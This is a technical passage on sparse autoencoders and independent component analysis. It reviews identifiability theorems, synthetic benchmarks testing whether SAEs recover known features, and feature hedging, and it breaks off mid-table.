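Independent component analysis (ICA) is a family of methods that use what PCA leaves out. They assume that the data are a linear mixture of independent sources and look for the directions that separate them. For example, two microphones might each record a different mixture of two people speaking. Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, explain the principle with the central limit theorem, by which a sum of independent variables tends to be closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves. Any weighted sum of the coordinates is also a weighted sum of the sources. It is therefore least Gaussian when it contains just one source, so ICA can find the sources by searching for the least Gaussian weighted sums.

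A common measure of departure from the Gaussian is kurtosis. For a variable y with mean 0 and variance 1 it is

kurt(y) = E[y⁴] − 3

where E means the average. It is zero for a Gaussian and large for a variable that is usually near its mean and occasionally far from it. For a feature that is present at a fixed strength on a share p of inputs, it works out as

1/(p(1 − p)) − 6

The formula for kurtosis does not include a feature's strength, so at a firing rate of 5% both A and B have a kurtosis of about 15, although A has 25 times the variance.

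Whitening, the first step in finding the two features, rescales the data to have variance 1 in every direction. In two dimensions, only the angle of rotation is then unknown. Each weighted sum with variance 1 is z₁ times the rescaled A plus z₂ times the rescaled B, with z₁² + z₂² = 1, and its kurtosis is 15z₁⁴ + 15z₂⁴. The kurtosis is 15 when the sum contains only A or only B, and falls to 7.5 when the two weights are equal in size. For Gaussian data it would be zero at every angle.

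Using PCA as a first step can remove weak features that a better second step would have found. Hyvärinen and Oja suggest discarding directions of very low variance during whitening, because this often reduces noise. In the example with noise along (1, 0), the direction that reveals B has 0.12% of the variance, so following this advice would discard B.

The sparse coding of Olshausen and Field is a close relative of ICA. Their penalty on the strengths corresponds to assuming that each strength's distribution across images has a sharp peak at zero and occasional large values. They kept variance from dominating by filtering the images to compensate for the high variance of low spatial frequencies, and by repeatedly adjusting the length of each direction so that all strengths had equal variance. The learned directions gave strengths with a kurtosis of 20, but random directions gave 7, because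 the method chooses strengths that are as sparse as possible for whatever directions it has. Sparse strengths alone are therefore weak evidence that the directions are right.

Sparsity is only one way of being non-Gaussian. A feature present on half of the inputs has a kurtosis of −2. ICA can use this because it looks for kurtosis that differs from zero in either direction, but an L1 penalty assumes positive kurtosis. Suppose two perpendicular features of strength 1 are each present on half of the inputs, so that the four possible activations form a square. With the true directions, the average sum of strengths is 1. A dictionary centred on the middle of the square, with one latent pointing at each corner, lowers it to 0.71. The L1 penalty therefore favours directions 45 degrees from the true ones. Hyvärinen and Oja likewise warn that a version of ICA that assumes a distribution for the sources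 in advance gives "completely wrong results" if that assumption is wrong.

A feature can also have zero kurtosis without being Gaussian. The formula gives zero at a firing rate of about 21%, where the feature is still either present or absent. Forré (2026) points out in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* that the theory requires only that the sources are not Gaussian. Kurtosis is a convenient measure for finding non-Gaussian sources, and other measures work where it fails.

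### What this says about the noise

ICA works with at most one Gaussian source. In the example with noise along (1, 0), the noise is that source and B is the other, so the full distribution of activations determines B's direction, even though L0 and L1 do not. Forré proves the stronger result that if no independent Gaussian part can be split off from any of the sources, their directions are determined even when Gaussian noise of any shape is added, including noise confined to a single direction. B meets this condition because it takes only two values, whereas a variable with a Gaussian part would take a continuous range of values. The theorem also covers the thousand-dimensional noise.

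The data determine the answer, but finding it can still be difficult. In the thousand-dimensional case, the kurtosis is about 7 along B's direction but typically below 0.0001 along a random direction. A search that starts from a random direction and moves towards higher kurtosis would have almost nothing to guide it at first.

The requirement that sources be non-Gaussian has exceptions too. *On the Identifiability of Sparse ICA without Assuming Non-Gaussianity* (Ng, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) shows that variances and covariances can be enough to identify even Gaussian sources if each source affects the observed variables in a sufficiently different pattern. This replaces an assumption about how often features are active with one about which coordinates they affect. For activations, feature directions would have to line up with individual neurons to some extent, which superposition makes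 doubtful.

Superposition is also the main limit of these results. Forré's theorem requires the directions to be linearly independent, so there can be no more sources than dimensions. With more sources, the strengths are not determined even when the directions are known. Lewicki and Sejnowski illustrate this with two-dimensional data that lie along three axes. Any point in the plane is then a combination of the three directions in infinitely many ways, and the choice depends on what one assumes about the strengths. With directions at 0, 60 and 120 degrees, the first direction alone reproduces an activation of (1, 0) with strength 1. If the strengths are assumed to be Gaussian, the best combination is the one with the smallest sum of squares. It uses all three directions, with strengths 0.67, 0.33 and −0.33, and its sum of squares is 0.67 instead of 1. Minimising the sum of absolute values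 instead selects the first direction alone, with a sum of 1 against 1.33. In superposition, the assumption that features are rare is therefore needed both to identify the directions and to work out which of them are active on each input.

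## What the recovery theorems assume

Several theorems from 2025 and 2026 ask when sparsity is a strong enough assumption for an SAE to recover the true features. Most start from the usual sum of feature directions and strengths, with noise added:

x = Dz + e

The n columns of D are the true feature directions, each of length 1, and z lists their strengths on one input. At most k of the strengths differ from zero, so z is "k-sparse". The noise e varies across inputs, but its length is at most ε. Some of the theorems leave out the noise. An SAE's decoder has the same form as D, and the order of its directions doesn't matter for recovery.

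The bound on the noise matters because in the earlier example, where noise with a standard deviation of 10 hid a feature of strength 2, any bound would be far larger than the feature. We could count that noise as an extra feature instead, but it would be active on every input.

Researchers use "recovery" and "identifiability" for several different claims. A theorem may prove that each activation has only one sparse code once the directions are known, without proving that the true dictionary gives the lowest training loss. Even if the true dictionary does give the lowest loss, training may not find it.

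### When an activation has only one sparse code

Suppose there is no noise and an activation has two k-sparse codes, z and z′. Then Dz = Dz′, so D(z − z′) = 0. Each code has at most k nonzero entries, so z − z′ has at most 2k. If every set of 2k columns of D is linearly independent, then z − z′ must be zero, so the code is unique.

The three directions at 0, 60 and 120 degrees satisfy this condition for k = 1, because any two of them are independent, but not for k = 2, because any three directions in a plane are dependent. For example, the activation (1, 0) is both the first direction with strength 1 and the second direction minus the third.

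The condition that any 2k columns be linearly independent can hold only if k is at most d/2, because any d + 1 columns in d dimensions are dependent. Random directions satisfy it up to that limit, however many there are, so uniqueness is easy to get when there is no noise.

With noise, near-dependence is also a problem. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, therefore require that

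‖Dv‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

for every 2k-sparse v, where γ is a positive constant. If two k-sparse codes both reproduce an activation to within ε, then D(z − z′) has length at most 2ε, so the codes differ by at most 2ε/γ. For two directions five degrees apart, γ is at most 0.06, so errors of 0.01 could hide a difference of 0.3 between the codes.

The usual way to guarantee a large γ is incoherence, meaning that all the directions are nearly perpendicular. If no two have an absolute cosine similarity above μ, then γ² is at least 1 − (2k − 1)μ. Among 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions, some pair must have an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.033, so the formula cannot guarantee uniqueness beyond k = 15. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) trained SAEs of this size with k = 40 in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*. Most sets of 80 directions will be much further from linear dependence than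 the worst case, but there are too many to check.

Nelson and colleagues get around this by checking only the sets that occur. For any two inputs, they take all the latents active on either one and require that

(1 − δ)‖v‖² ≤ ‖Dv‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖v‖²

for every v that uses only those latents. A small δ means that these directions are nearly perpendicular. Researchers can estimate how well a trained SAE meets this condition, and can add a penalty to training that improves it. The guarantee then covers only inputs like those in the training data.

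They also prove that a stable dictionary doesn't ensure stable codes. For k = 2, their construction amounts to four directions in a plane: (1, 0), (0, 1), and two more between them, such as (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1) scaled to length 1. The activation (1, 1) can be written as the sum of the first two directions with strengths of 1 each, or of the other two with strengths of about 0.75 each. Two SAEs could share this dictionary, reconstruct equally well and never activate the same latents. The construction is extreme because all its directions lie in a space of only k dimensions, where a limit of k active latents rules out nothing. It doesn't show that trained SAEs learn such dictionaries.

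### Why a network's activations might fit the model

The model x = Dz + e is itself an assumption about the network. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, derive something close to it for classifiers. In their setting, each input has k-sparse features z, and the probabilities of the labels depend on z only through a smaller set of weighted sums, A\*z. They prove that if the layer before the output has enough dimensions, every network with the lowest possible loss has activations of the form

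h(z) = Az + ν(z)

where ν(z) is a part that the output ignores. The matrix A confuses two sets of features only if A\* does. So if no 2k columns of A\* are dependent, the same holds for A, and the part of the activation that the output reads has a unique k-sparse code.

Their theorem concerns the network under study, so an SAE would still have to learn A. The SAE could go wrong because the classifier's loss does not limit ν(z), which may be nonlinear and could carry most of the variance. An SAE trained on the whole activation has to reconstruct ν(z) along with the part that matters.

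The layer must have at least as many dimensions as the labels depend on. Zhou and Klindt prove that with fewer dimensions, the best encoder is generally nonlinear, in which case no fixed set of directions describes the activations exactly. A language model chooses among far more tokens than its activations have dimensions, so it isn't clear that it meets this condition.

### Identifying the directions

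To see how data can reveal directions that aren't already known, suppose that k = 2 and there is no noise. Inputs with features A and B give activations in the plane spanned by A's and B's directions. If the two strengths vary independently, the activations spread out enough to identify the plane, but many pairs of directions in it would describe them equally well. Activations from inputs with A and C lie in another plane, and the two planes meet in a single line, which is A's direction.

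This argument requires A to occur with different features in different samples. If A and B always occurred together, every plane containing A's direction would also contain B's, and nothing would distinguish the two directions. If their strengths also kept a fixed ratio, the pair would look like one feature. The directions need to be well separated here too, because noise blurs the planes, and two planes that meet at a small angle then give a poor estimate of the line where they intersect.

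*When Can Dictionary Learning Uniquely Recover Sparse Data from Subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2015) gives a classical version of this result. If every 2k columns of the dictionary D are linearly independent and the data contain enough varied k-sparse combinations of those columns, then any other dictionary of the same size that reproduces the data with k-sparse codes has the same column directions.

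Peng and colleagues extend this to dictionaries of other sizes. Under their conditions, any dictionary that reproduces every activation exactly must use at least k directions on some input, or at least 2k if it has fewer directions than there are features. These conditions require every possible set of k features to occur, with varied strengths. For 4,096 features and k = 40, there are about 10⁹⁶ such sets.

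A feature that appears only in the presence of another is a common exception. Every text about tennis is about sport, for example, but not the reverse. Let p be the direction for sport and c the direction for tennis, with strengths s and t. Peng and colleagues point out that, for any positive number λ,

sp + tc = (s + λt)p + t(c − λp)

Both sides use two latents, and each latent is active on the same inputs as before. Sparsity therefore determines when the tennis latent should fire but not its direction. The noise latent in the earlier example could absorb part of feature B in the same way.

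Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, do not assume that the number of features is known. They show that, in a suitable dataset, any other valid dictionary either has nearly the same directions or splits some features into several latents whose combination gives the original direction. Their result requires non-negative strengths, a fixed limit on the number of features per input, nearly perpendicular directions and features that are not too weak when present. It also requires that features rarely occur together. Among the inputs with one feature, the share that also has any other given feature must be much smaller than 1/√n, where n is the number of features. With a million features, that is much less than 0.1%. An input about tennis is also about sport, so this pair would exceed the limit by a factor of at least a thousand.

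### Agreement between two SAEs

Nelson and colleagues prove a result about two SAEs trained on the same data, without reference to true features. It has six assumptions:

- The directions of the latents active on any two inputs are nearly perpendicular, in the sense of the δ condition.
- Active sets vary enough that for every latent, some two sets have only that latent in common. Any two latents must also appear in sets that share nothing.
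- Both SAEs reconstruct every activation to within a small error ε.
- Within each active set, the strengths vary in all k dimensions.
- The activations have bounded length.
- The strengths are the best least-squares fit for the latents that are active.

If these conditions hold, the two SAEs have nearly the same directions and strengths, up to the order and sign of the latents, and the difference shrinks to zero as ε does. As in the argument with the planes, the proof uses a varied set of inputs to match each active set in one SAE to an active set in the other, then uses the overlaps between active sets to match individual latents.

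After a conference accepted the paper, Nelson and colleagues translated the proof, with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, into Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. The translation showed that their original assumption about varied strengths was too weak. They had assumed a varied set of inputs that share an active set in one SAE, but the proof needs those inputs to share an active set in the other SAE as well. They now assume that the strengths fill a region of positive volume. The Lean version covers a simplified theorem without probabilities.

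The theorem does not establish whether the two SAEs have found the true features. If the true features met all six assumptions and there were as many of them as latents, the same argument should apply to one SAE and the true features. Nobody can check whether these conditions hold for a language model, and Nelson and colleagues do not claim that SAEs recover the true features. Agreement is still a useful test, because two SAEs that disagree cannot both be right.

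### Whether the true dictionary minimises the loss

Uniqueness theorems compare only dictionaries that already fit the data using sparse codes. An SAE minimises a particular loss, and another dictionary may have a lower loss than the true one, as happened with the L1 penalty when two features were each present on half of the inputs. Gribonval and Schnass (2010), in *Dictionary Identification*, proved that the true dictionary is usually a local minimum of the L1 criterion when its directions are sufficiently incoherent and the strengths are random and sparse. This means that no small change to the dictionary lowers the sum of the strengths. The proof covers only dictionaries with no more directions than dimensions, and a local minimum need not be the lowest point overall.

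Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, analyse a simpler SAE with ReLU latents and no sparsity penalty. It has no constants, and it uses the same directions to detect and to reconstruct. They give a closed-form solution for features that share dimensions by pointing in opposite directions or to the corners of a regular polygon. In their solution the latents point exactly along the true directions, but the strengths can still be wrong:

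| Feature directions | True strengths | Recovered strengths |
|---|---|---|
| One feature perpendicular to an opposite pair | 0.5, 1.0, 0.8 | 0.5, 0.2, 0 |
| Three features 120 degrees apart | 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.3, 0, 0 |

Cui and colleagues call these effects feature shrinking and feature vanishing. They happen because each latent also responds to the other features that are present. In these arrangements the overlaps are negative, so other features can only lower a latent's strength. This differs from the shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes, since the loss here has no penalty.

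The two examples fail for different reasons. In the first, the activation depends only on the difference between the two strengths, 1.0 and 0.8, so no method could recover both. Two opposite directions are linearly dependent, which violates the uniqueness condition even for k = 1, although a single active feature can still be recovered if strengths cannot be negative. In the second, the three directions sum to zero, so subtracting 0.3 from every strength leaves the activation unchanged and gives an exact code with strengths 0.4, 0.2 and 0. A better encoder could find this code, but a single step of weighted sums followed by ReLU does not.

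The second example also shows that the closed form needs a further condition. The theorem allows three or more latents. Four latents along the positive and negative axes of the plane reconstruct every activation exactly, but the true directions reconstruct (0.17, 0.30) as (0, 0.30), so they don't have the lowest loss when there are four latents.

Cui and colleagues then consider features that are absent from nearly all inputs. In the limit, no input has more than one feature, so features don't interfere and the true directions give the lowest loss with the correct strengths. They also conclude that this solution is unique when there are as many latents as features, which again seems too strong. If four features point along the positive and negative axes, four latents rotated by 45 degrees also reconstruct everything exactly, and a loss without a sparsity term does not distinguish the two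 solutions. The theorem also assumes that no two directions have a positive cosine, so there can be at most twice as many features as dimensions. Their result is convincing as a warning about strengths when several features are present at once, but weaker as a guarantee of recovery.

Peng and colleagues keep the limit of k active latents and consider dictionaries too small to hold every feature. Let T(m) be the sum of the firing rates of all features except the m most common. They prove that if a dictionary of size m has a loss within a constant factor of the best possible, it contains a close match for every feature whose firing rate is at least C × T(m), for some constant C. They assume that each pair of features sometimes appears apart and that k is correct.

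As the dictionary grows, T(m) falls and the guarantee covers rarer features. If the feature with rank i has a firing rate proportional to 1/i², then T(m) is roughly proportional to 1/m and the number of guaranteed features grows with √m, so doubling that number requires a dictionary four times larger. In simulations, Peng and colleagues recovered far more features than the theorem guarantees. A variant for features like tennis and sport guarantees that the latents fire on the right inputs, but not that they have the right directions.

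Their theory predicts that SAEs of different sizes share their most common features. They tested this on two embedding models, which turn whole texts into vectors. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE up to 131,072 latents. Between SAEs trained on different texts, 26 to 59% of directions matched, compared with at most 15% and typically 1% for principal components. Two directions counted as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees. Such matches are very unlikely by chance in thousands of dimensions, but recovery in the theorem requires a much closer match.

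### Whether training finds it

Chen and colleagues do analyse training, but for a modified algorithm. Instead of a sparsity penalty, their practical version sets a target firing rate for each group of latents and adjusts the constants b in the encoder to keep the latents near it. For the proof they use one group with a fixed negative constant, so that each latent fires only on the small share of inputs that lie furthest along its direction.

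At each training step, a latent's direction moves towards a weighted average of the inputs that activate it. If the direction starts slightly closer to feature A than to the others, inputs with A are overrepresented among those that activate it. The average then shifts towards A, and at the next step inputs with A are even more overrepresented. In a wide enough dictionary, every feature has some latent that starts slightly closer to it than to the other features. Chen and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, at least one latent for each feature ends up arbitrarily close to that feature's direction.

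The proof assumes that the data contain no noise and that the true directions are random. Chen and colleagues also scale the SAE's output down towards zero, so the latents no longer affect one another. In ordinary training, a latent that captures a feature leaves less of it for the others to reconstruct. Without that competition, many latents could learn the same feature, so the algorithm behaves more like many separate searches than like a usual SAE. The proof shows that training can find the features, but it does not cover the SAEs that most researchers use.

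Nelson and colleagues' experiments suggest that ordinary training is a real obstacle. They trained pairs of SAEs on Pythia-160M that differed only in their random starting points, then matched the latents:

| SAE | Squared error | Average cosine similarity | Overlap of active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.81 | 40% |
| With negative strengths allowed | 0.177 | 0.87 | 63% |
| Also with a penalty for nearly dependent directions | 0.179 | 0.86 | 53% |
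| Also with a five-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.80 | 38% |

The overlap between two SAEs is the number of latents active in both divided by the number active in either. The five-step encoder can find better codes than a single-step encoder, and it made pairs of SAEs agree almost perfectly on artificial data. On Pythia-160M it gave the lowest reconstruction error but the least agreement. Nelson and colleagues attribute the low agreement to the training process, because the five-step encoder is clearly strong enough to reconstruct the activations.

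### The strength of weak features

These theorems restrict feature strengths without ranking features by variance. Chen and colleagues assume that every feature has the same average strength when present, up to a constant factor. Peng and colleagues assume that strengths are spread over the same range for every set of features. When strengths are comparable, the most common features are also roughly those with the most variance. Peng and colleagues' guarantee therefore doesn't cover a feature that is common but a hundred times weaker than the rest.

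Nelson and colleagues do not assume comparable strengths, but their limit on the reconstruction error depends on how much the strengths vary. Their formula implies that the error on every input must stay below 1/24 of the largest strength that the weakest latent reaches. If a network represents a feature ten times more weakly, the allowed error is ten times smaller. They scaled the activations of Pythia-160M to length 1, and their lowest squared error was 0.148, which corresponds to an error of about 0.38. For the guarantee to apply, the weakest latent would need to reach a strength above 9, more than nine times the length of the whole activation. Their theorem explains which properties help SAEs agree, but its guarantee does not apply to the SAEs they trained.

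### How each assumption can fail

| Assumption | What its failure would look like |
|---|---|
| Each feature is one fixed direction | Several latents divide up a single feature, as could happen with the circle of weekdays |
| Few features are present on each input | Latents stand for combinations of dense features, or their strengths shrink and vanish |
| Directions are far from dependent | SAEs with the same dictionary activate different latents on the same input |
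| Features appear in many combinations | A latent mixes features that the data never separate |
| No feature depends on another's presence | The dependent feature's latent fires on the right inputs, but its direction contains an arbitrary amount of the other feature |
| Strengths vary independently | Features whose strengths keep a fixed ratio merge into one latent |
| Noise is small compared with every feature | Weak features are missing, or their directions change between training runs |
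| Features have similar strengths | The dictionary represents the strong features well and leaves weak ones in the reconstruction error |
| k matches the number of features present | If k is too small, latents merge features. If it is too large, mixed directions cost nothing |
| The encoder can find the sparse code | The directions are right but the strengths are wrong, and a slower search with the same dictionary gives better ones |
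| Training reaches the lowest loss | SAEs with different random starting points reach similar losses with different dictionaries |

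## Artificial activations whose true features are known

The recovery theorems do not cover the SAEs that most researchers train, but experiments can test whether those SAEs recover known features. A researcher chooses the feature directions, generates activations from them, trains an ordinary SAE on those activations and compares the learned dictionary with the chosen directions.

### 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

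In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Anton Korznikov and colleagues chose 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as the true features. Each activation was the sum of the features present, with strengths around 1 and no noise. Features occurred independently, with 20 present on average. They trained four kinds of SAE on these activations: TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, a variant with nested dictionaries. Every SAE had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so its width and sparsity matched the data.

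In one version of the data, every feature fired 0.625% of the time. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. BatchTopK had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8 for only three of the 3,200, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka did about as badly. Yet these three SAEs had an explained variance of about 0.67, which many researchers would consider fairly good. With 3,200 directions to choose from, 20 latents can fit most of a 100-dimensional activation even if nearly all the directions are wrong.

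In the other version, the firing rates had a long tail, as they do in SAEs trained on language models, ranging from about 6% down to about one input in 300,000. Half of the features were present on fewer than one input in 2,000. All four SAEs reached an explained variance of 0.71. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7 to 9%, almost all of them among the most frequent. Matryoshka found a few more features of medium frequency but missed some of the most frequent ones.

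These percentages understate how much of the activity the SAEs could represent, because the firing rates were so uneven. The most frequent 8% of features account for about 55% of all firings, and the most frequent 43% for about 99%. A missing feature with strength s and firing rate p adds at most about ps² to the average squared error, which for a rare feature is almost the same as its variance, s²p(1 − p). So when an SAE learns only some of the features, ranking them by their effect on the training loss gives nearly the same order as ranking them by variance. In the earlier two-feature example, sparsity picked out a feature with 1/25 of the other's variance, but that example assumed that training finds the best dictionary.

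### Whether so crowded a setting is a fair test

The activations contain enough information to determine their sparse codes. Without noise, random directions in 100 dimensions give each activation a unique sparse code as long as no more than 50 features are present, but finding that code is harder. Shi and colleagues report that a single linear map needs a width nearly quadratic in the number of active features to read back every combination of them, which suggests about 400 dimensions for 20 features. Sparse optimisation, which searches for each input's code separately, needs a width proportional to the number of active features, up to a logarithmic factor. For 20 of 3,200 features, that is roughly 20 × ln(3,200/20) ≈ 100 dimensions, so even a good search would be near its limit here.

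An SAE's encoder is much closer to a linear map than to a search for the best combination of features. Suppose it reads each feature along that feature's true direction, and that all strengths are 1. The reading is 1 for a present feature and 0 for an absent one, plus interference from the other features present. Two random directions in 100 dimensions have a cosine similarity of about ±0.1, so the interference from 20 features has a standard deviation of √20 × 0.1 ≈ 0.45. About 40 of the 3,180 absent features would have a reading above 1, compared with about 10 of the 20 present features. If the encoder kept the 20 largest readings, only about seven would be from present features. Even an SAE with a perfect dictionary would therefore activate mostly wrong latents, and TopK's 99.9% applies only to directions.

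The TopK result shows that the data identify the directions and that a one-step encoder can be good enough for learning them, so the data don't explain why the other three variants failed. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the difference to TopK's hard limit on the number of active latents for each input, which they say leaves training less room to find alternative solutions, but they did not test this explanation.

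It is less clear whether the failure carries over to language models. Korznikov and colleagues used 32 features per dimension because SAEs in practice often have at least 32 latents per dimension, while earlier artificial tests had about two. But this ratio is a poor measure of crowding. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) instead take the absolute cosine similarity between each feature and its closest neighbour, and average it over all features. For random directions, this average falls quickly as dimensions are added and grows only slowly with the number of features. They estimate that it would be about 0.15 for a billion features in a model with 2,304 dimensions, the size of Gemma 2 2B. The same calculation gives about 0.36 for Korznikov and colleagues' 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. Reaching 0.36 in 2,304 dimensions would take more than 10⁶⁰ random directions.

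Korznikov and colleagues argue that recovery would only be harder in a more realistic setting, where features depend on one another. Dependence does make recovery harder, but realistic crowding would make it easier, so their argument doesn't show that recovery would be harder overall.

### A larger benchmark with correlation and hierarchy

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built SynthSAEBench to be closer to a language model in both respects. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, a crowding of 0.15 and an average of 34 features present per input. By the same interference calculation, the 34 largest readings would include about 30 of the 34 features present, instead of seven out of 20.

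Some features are more likely to occur together than others. The generator draws one Gaussian number per feature, with slight correlations between them, and a feature is present if its number exceeds a threshold that depends on its firing rate. Of the features, 10,880 form 128 trees. A feature in a tree can be present only if its parent is, and at most one child of any parent can be present. A child's strength scales with its parent's. "Dog" and "bird", for instance, could both be children of "animal". The firing rates again have a long tail, from 40% down to 0.05%.

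The benchmark's standard SAE has 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than there are features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five SAE variants on 200 million activations each, with L0 between 15 and 45.

A Matryoshka SAE trains several nested dictionaries at once. Here they consist of the first 128, the first 512, the first 2,048 and all 4,096 latents. The loss is the sum of their reconstruction errors, so the first 128 latents have to reconstruct the activations as well as they can on their own. This encourages them to learn common, general features. The design is meant to prevent absorption, in which a latent for a general feature stops firing when a more specific latent fires.

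A matching-pursuit SAE chooses latents one at a time, without an encoder. At each of k steps, it finds the latent onto whose direction the activation projects most strongly, subtracts that latent's contribution, and passes the remainder to the next step. Because each choice accounts for the previous ones, it can fit an activation more closely than a one-step encoder.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure the match between directions by pairing latents with features one to one and averaging their cosine similarities. They also treat each latent as a detector of the feature closest to it. Precision is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is present, and recall is the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent fires. F1 combines them:

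F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A latent that fires every time its feature is present, and the same number of times when the feature is absent, has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67.

The Matryoshka SAEs recovered the true feature directions best and had the highest F1, which peaked at about 0.88, although their explained variance was poor. The matching-pursuit SAEs had the highest explained variance but did poorly on both measures of recovery. BatchTopK and JumpReLU were in between and close to each other. This pattern persisted when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the strength of the correlations, the firing rates and the depth of the trees. For every SAE variant, a higher L0 improved recall but lowered precision.

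Supervised probes did much better than any SAE. Each probe was a logistic regression trained on labelled examples to predict whether one feature was present, and probes for the 4,096 most frequent features had an average F1 of 0.97. The comparison is not exact, because an SAE's score averages over whichever feature each latent happens to match. However, a probe and a JumpReLU SAE latent both compare a weighted sum of the activation with a threshold, so there are weights that detect the frequent features almost perfectly, and SAE training does not find them.

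Chanin and Garriga-Alonso kept all 16,384 features but varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. As the features became more crowded, the matching-pursuit SAEs explained more variance but recovered the features less well, while the other variants explained less variance. When directions overlap more, a step-by-step search has more ways to fit the rest of an activation by accident. The five-step encoder that Nelson and colleagues tried on Pythia-160M had a similar drawback.

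The ranking of the variants is not settled. Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four SAEs on SynthSAEBench and measured the average cosine similarity between each feature and its best match:

| SAE | Explained variance, L0 of 20 | Similarity, L0 of 20 | Explained variance, L0 of 100 | Similarity, L0 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| JumpReLU | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
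| BatchTopK | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| Matryoshka | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.38 |

A random dictionary of 4,096 directions would score a similarity of about 0.13. Matryoshka SAEs came last here but first in the experiments of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who did not test plain TopK. They also changed how Matryoshka SAEs revive unused latents, which clearly improved these SAEs at low L0. These differences suggest the training recipe matters at least as much as the type of SAE.

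In a separate comparison, Korznikov and colleagues found that TopK had no special advantage on Gemma 2 2B, and concluded that it led on artificial data because the setup was simple. Their SynthSAEBench results are evidence against this, because TopK also led on data with correlations and trees. The tests on Gemma could not measure feature recovery.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a minimum requirement. Its features are fixed directions, as SAEs assume, so an SAE that fails on it is unlikely to work on a language model. The argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because they had to guess how strong to make the correlations and how deep to make the trees, and a wrong guess could make the benchmark harder than a language model. The benchmark also has no later layers that use the activations, so it can test whether an SAE finds the features that are present but not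 whether it finds the ones a network uses.

### What a narrow dictionary does with correlated features

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* why an SAE with 4,096 latents for 16,384 features doesn't simply learn 4,096 of them properly and ignore the rest. If two features are correlated and only one has a latent, the SAE lowers its reconstruction error by mixing some of the other feature into that latent. They call this hedging.

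Suppose an SAE has a single latent, and there are two perpendicular features of strength 1. Feature A is present on 25% of inputs. Feature B is present on a fifth of the inputs with A, and never without A. The latent reads and writes along the same direction. If this direction is A, the SAE reconstructs inputs with only A exactly and misses B on the others. If the direction turns 13 degrees towards B, the errors change as follows:

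| Features present | Share of inputs | Squared error, latent along A | Squared error, latent turned 13° towards B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 75% | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 20% | 0 | 0.05 |
| A and B | 5% | 1 | 0.55 |
| Average | | 0.050 | 0.038 |

The turned latent is slightly wrong on many inputs, but it has much less error than the pure latent on inputs with both features, so its total squared error is lower. The total is lowest at an angle of thirteen degrees, where the latent contains 0.24 times as much of B as of A. When Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE on data with these firing rates, the ratio was about a quarter. A stronger L1 penalty didn't help, because B never occurs without A, so the mixed latent fires on exactly the same inputs as the pure one.

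Hedging also happens when features tend to avoid each other. Suppose B is present on 10% of inputs with A and on 20% of inputs without it. The decoder's constants can then include 0.2 times B, the average amount on inputs without A. When A's latent fires, that amount is too large by 0.1, so the best direction for the latent is A − 0.1B. For a latent that fires exactly when A is present, the best direction in general is

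A + [P(B given A) − P(B given no A)] × B

This explains the results of Chanin and colleagues for independent features, where the bracket is zero. In their experiment, the latent learned A correctly and the constants absorbed 0.2 of B, equal to B's firing rate.

Negative mixing is the more worrying kind, because most pairs of topics in text rarely occur together. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative amount of Harry Potter. An L1 penalty can't prevent this either, since a negative amount of B never makes the latent fire more often. The penalty can prevent mixing if the features are positively correlated but B sometimes occurs without A, because the mixed latent would then fire on some inputs that contain only B.

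When the SAE had a latent for each feature, the same correlations did no harm in these small examples. A wider SAE should therefore hedge less, and Chanin and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 2B. They trained an SAE, then continued training two copies for equally long, one with 64 added latents and one without. If the old latents had been mixing in features that the new ones took over, the old latents' directions should have changed along the new latents' directions. This change was larger than chance at every width from 128 to 65,536 latents, and much larger at widths of 4,096 and below.

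In one case, the new latent responded to style sheet links in web pages. The old latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for such links. A general feature seems to have lost part of a more specific one, although a single example can only illustrate the effect.

The inner dictionaries of a Matryoshka SAE are narrow, so they hedge more. Chanin and colleagues point out that hedging adds a positive amount of the specific features to a general latent's encoder, while absorption adds a negative amount. In an example with one general and three specific features, giving the inner dictionary's loss a weight of 0.25 made the two errors almost cancel. On Gemma 2 2B, weighting each inner dictionary's loss at about 0.75 times that of the next larger one improved several measures. But no single weight balances the errors for every feature,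 and even when they cancel, the latent depends on the training data having the same correlations as the data it will be used on.

### What happens when L0 is wrong

An SAE with enough latents can still mix features if too few of them may be active. Suppose an SAE has one latent for each of two perpendicular features, A and B, which both have strength 1. 40% of inputs contain neither feature, 20% only A, 20% only B and 20% both, an average of 0.8 features per input. The average number of active latents is fixed, but the SAE can spread them unevenly across inputs, as BatchTopK does. The decoder bias is zero. The table compares the lowest average squared error for three dictionaries: the true directions, a pair turned 22.5 degrees towards each other, and a pair turned 10 degrees apart.

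| Average number of active latents allowed | True directions | Turned towards each other | Turned apart |
|---|---|---|---|
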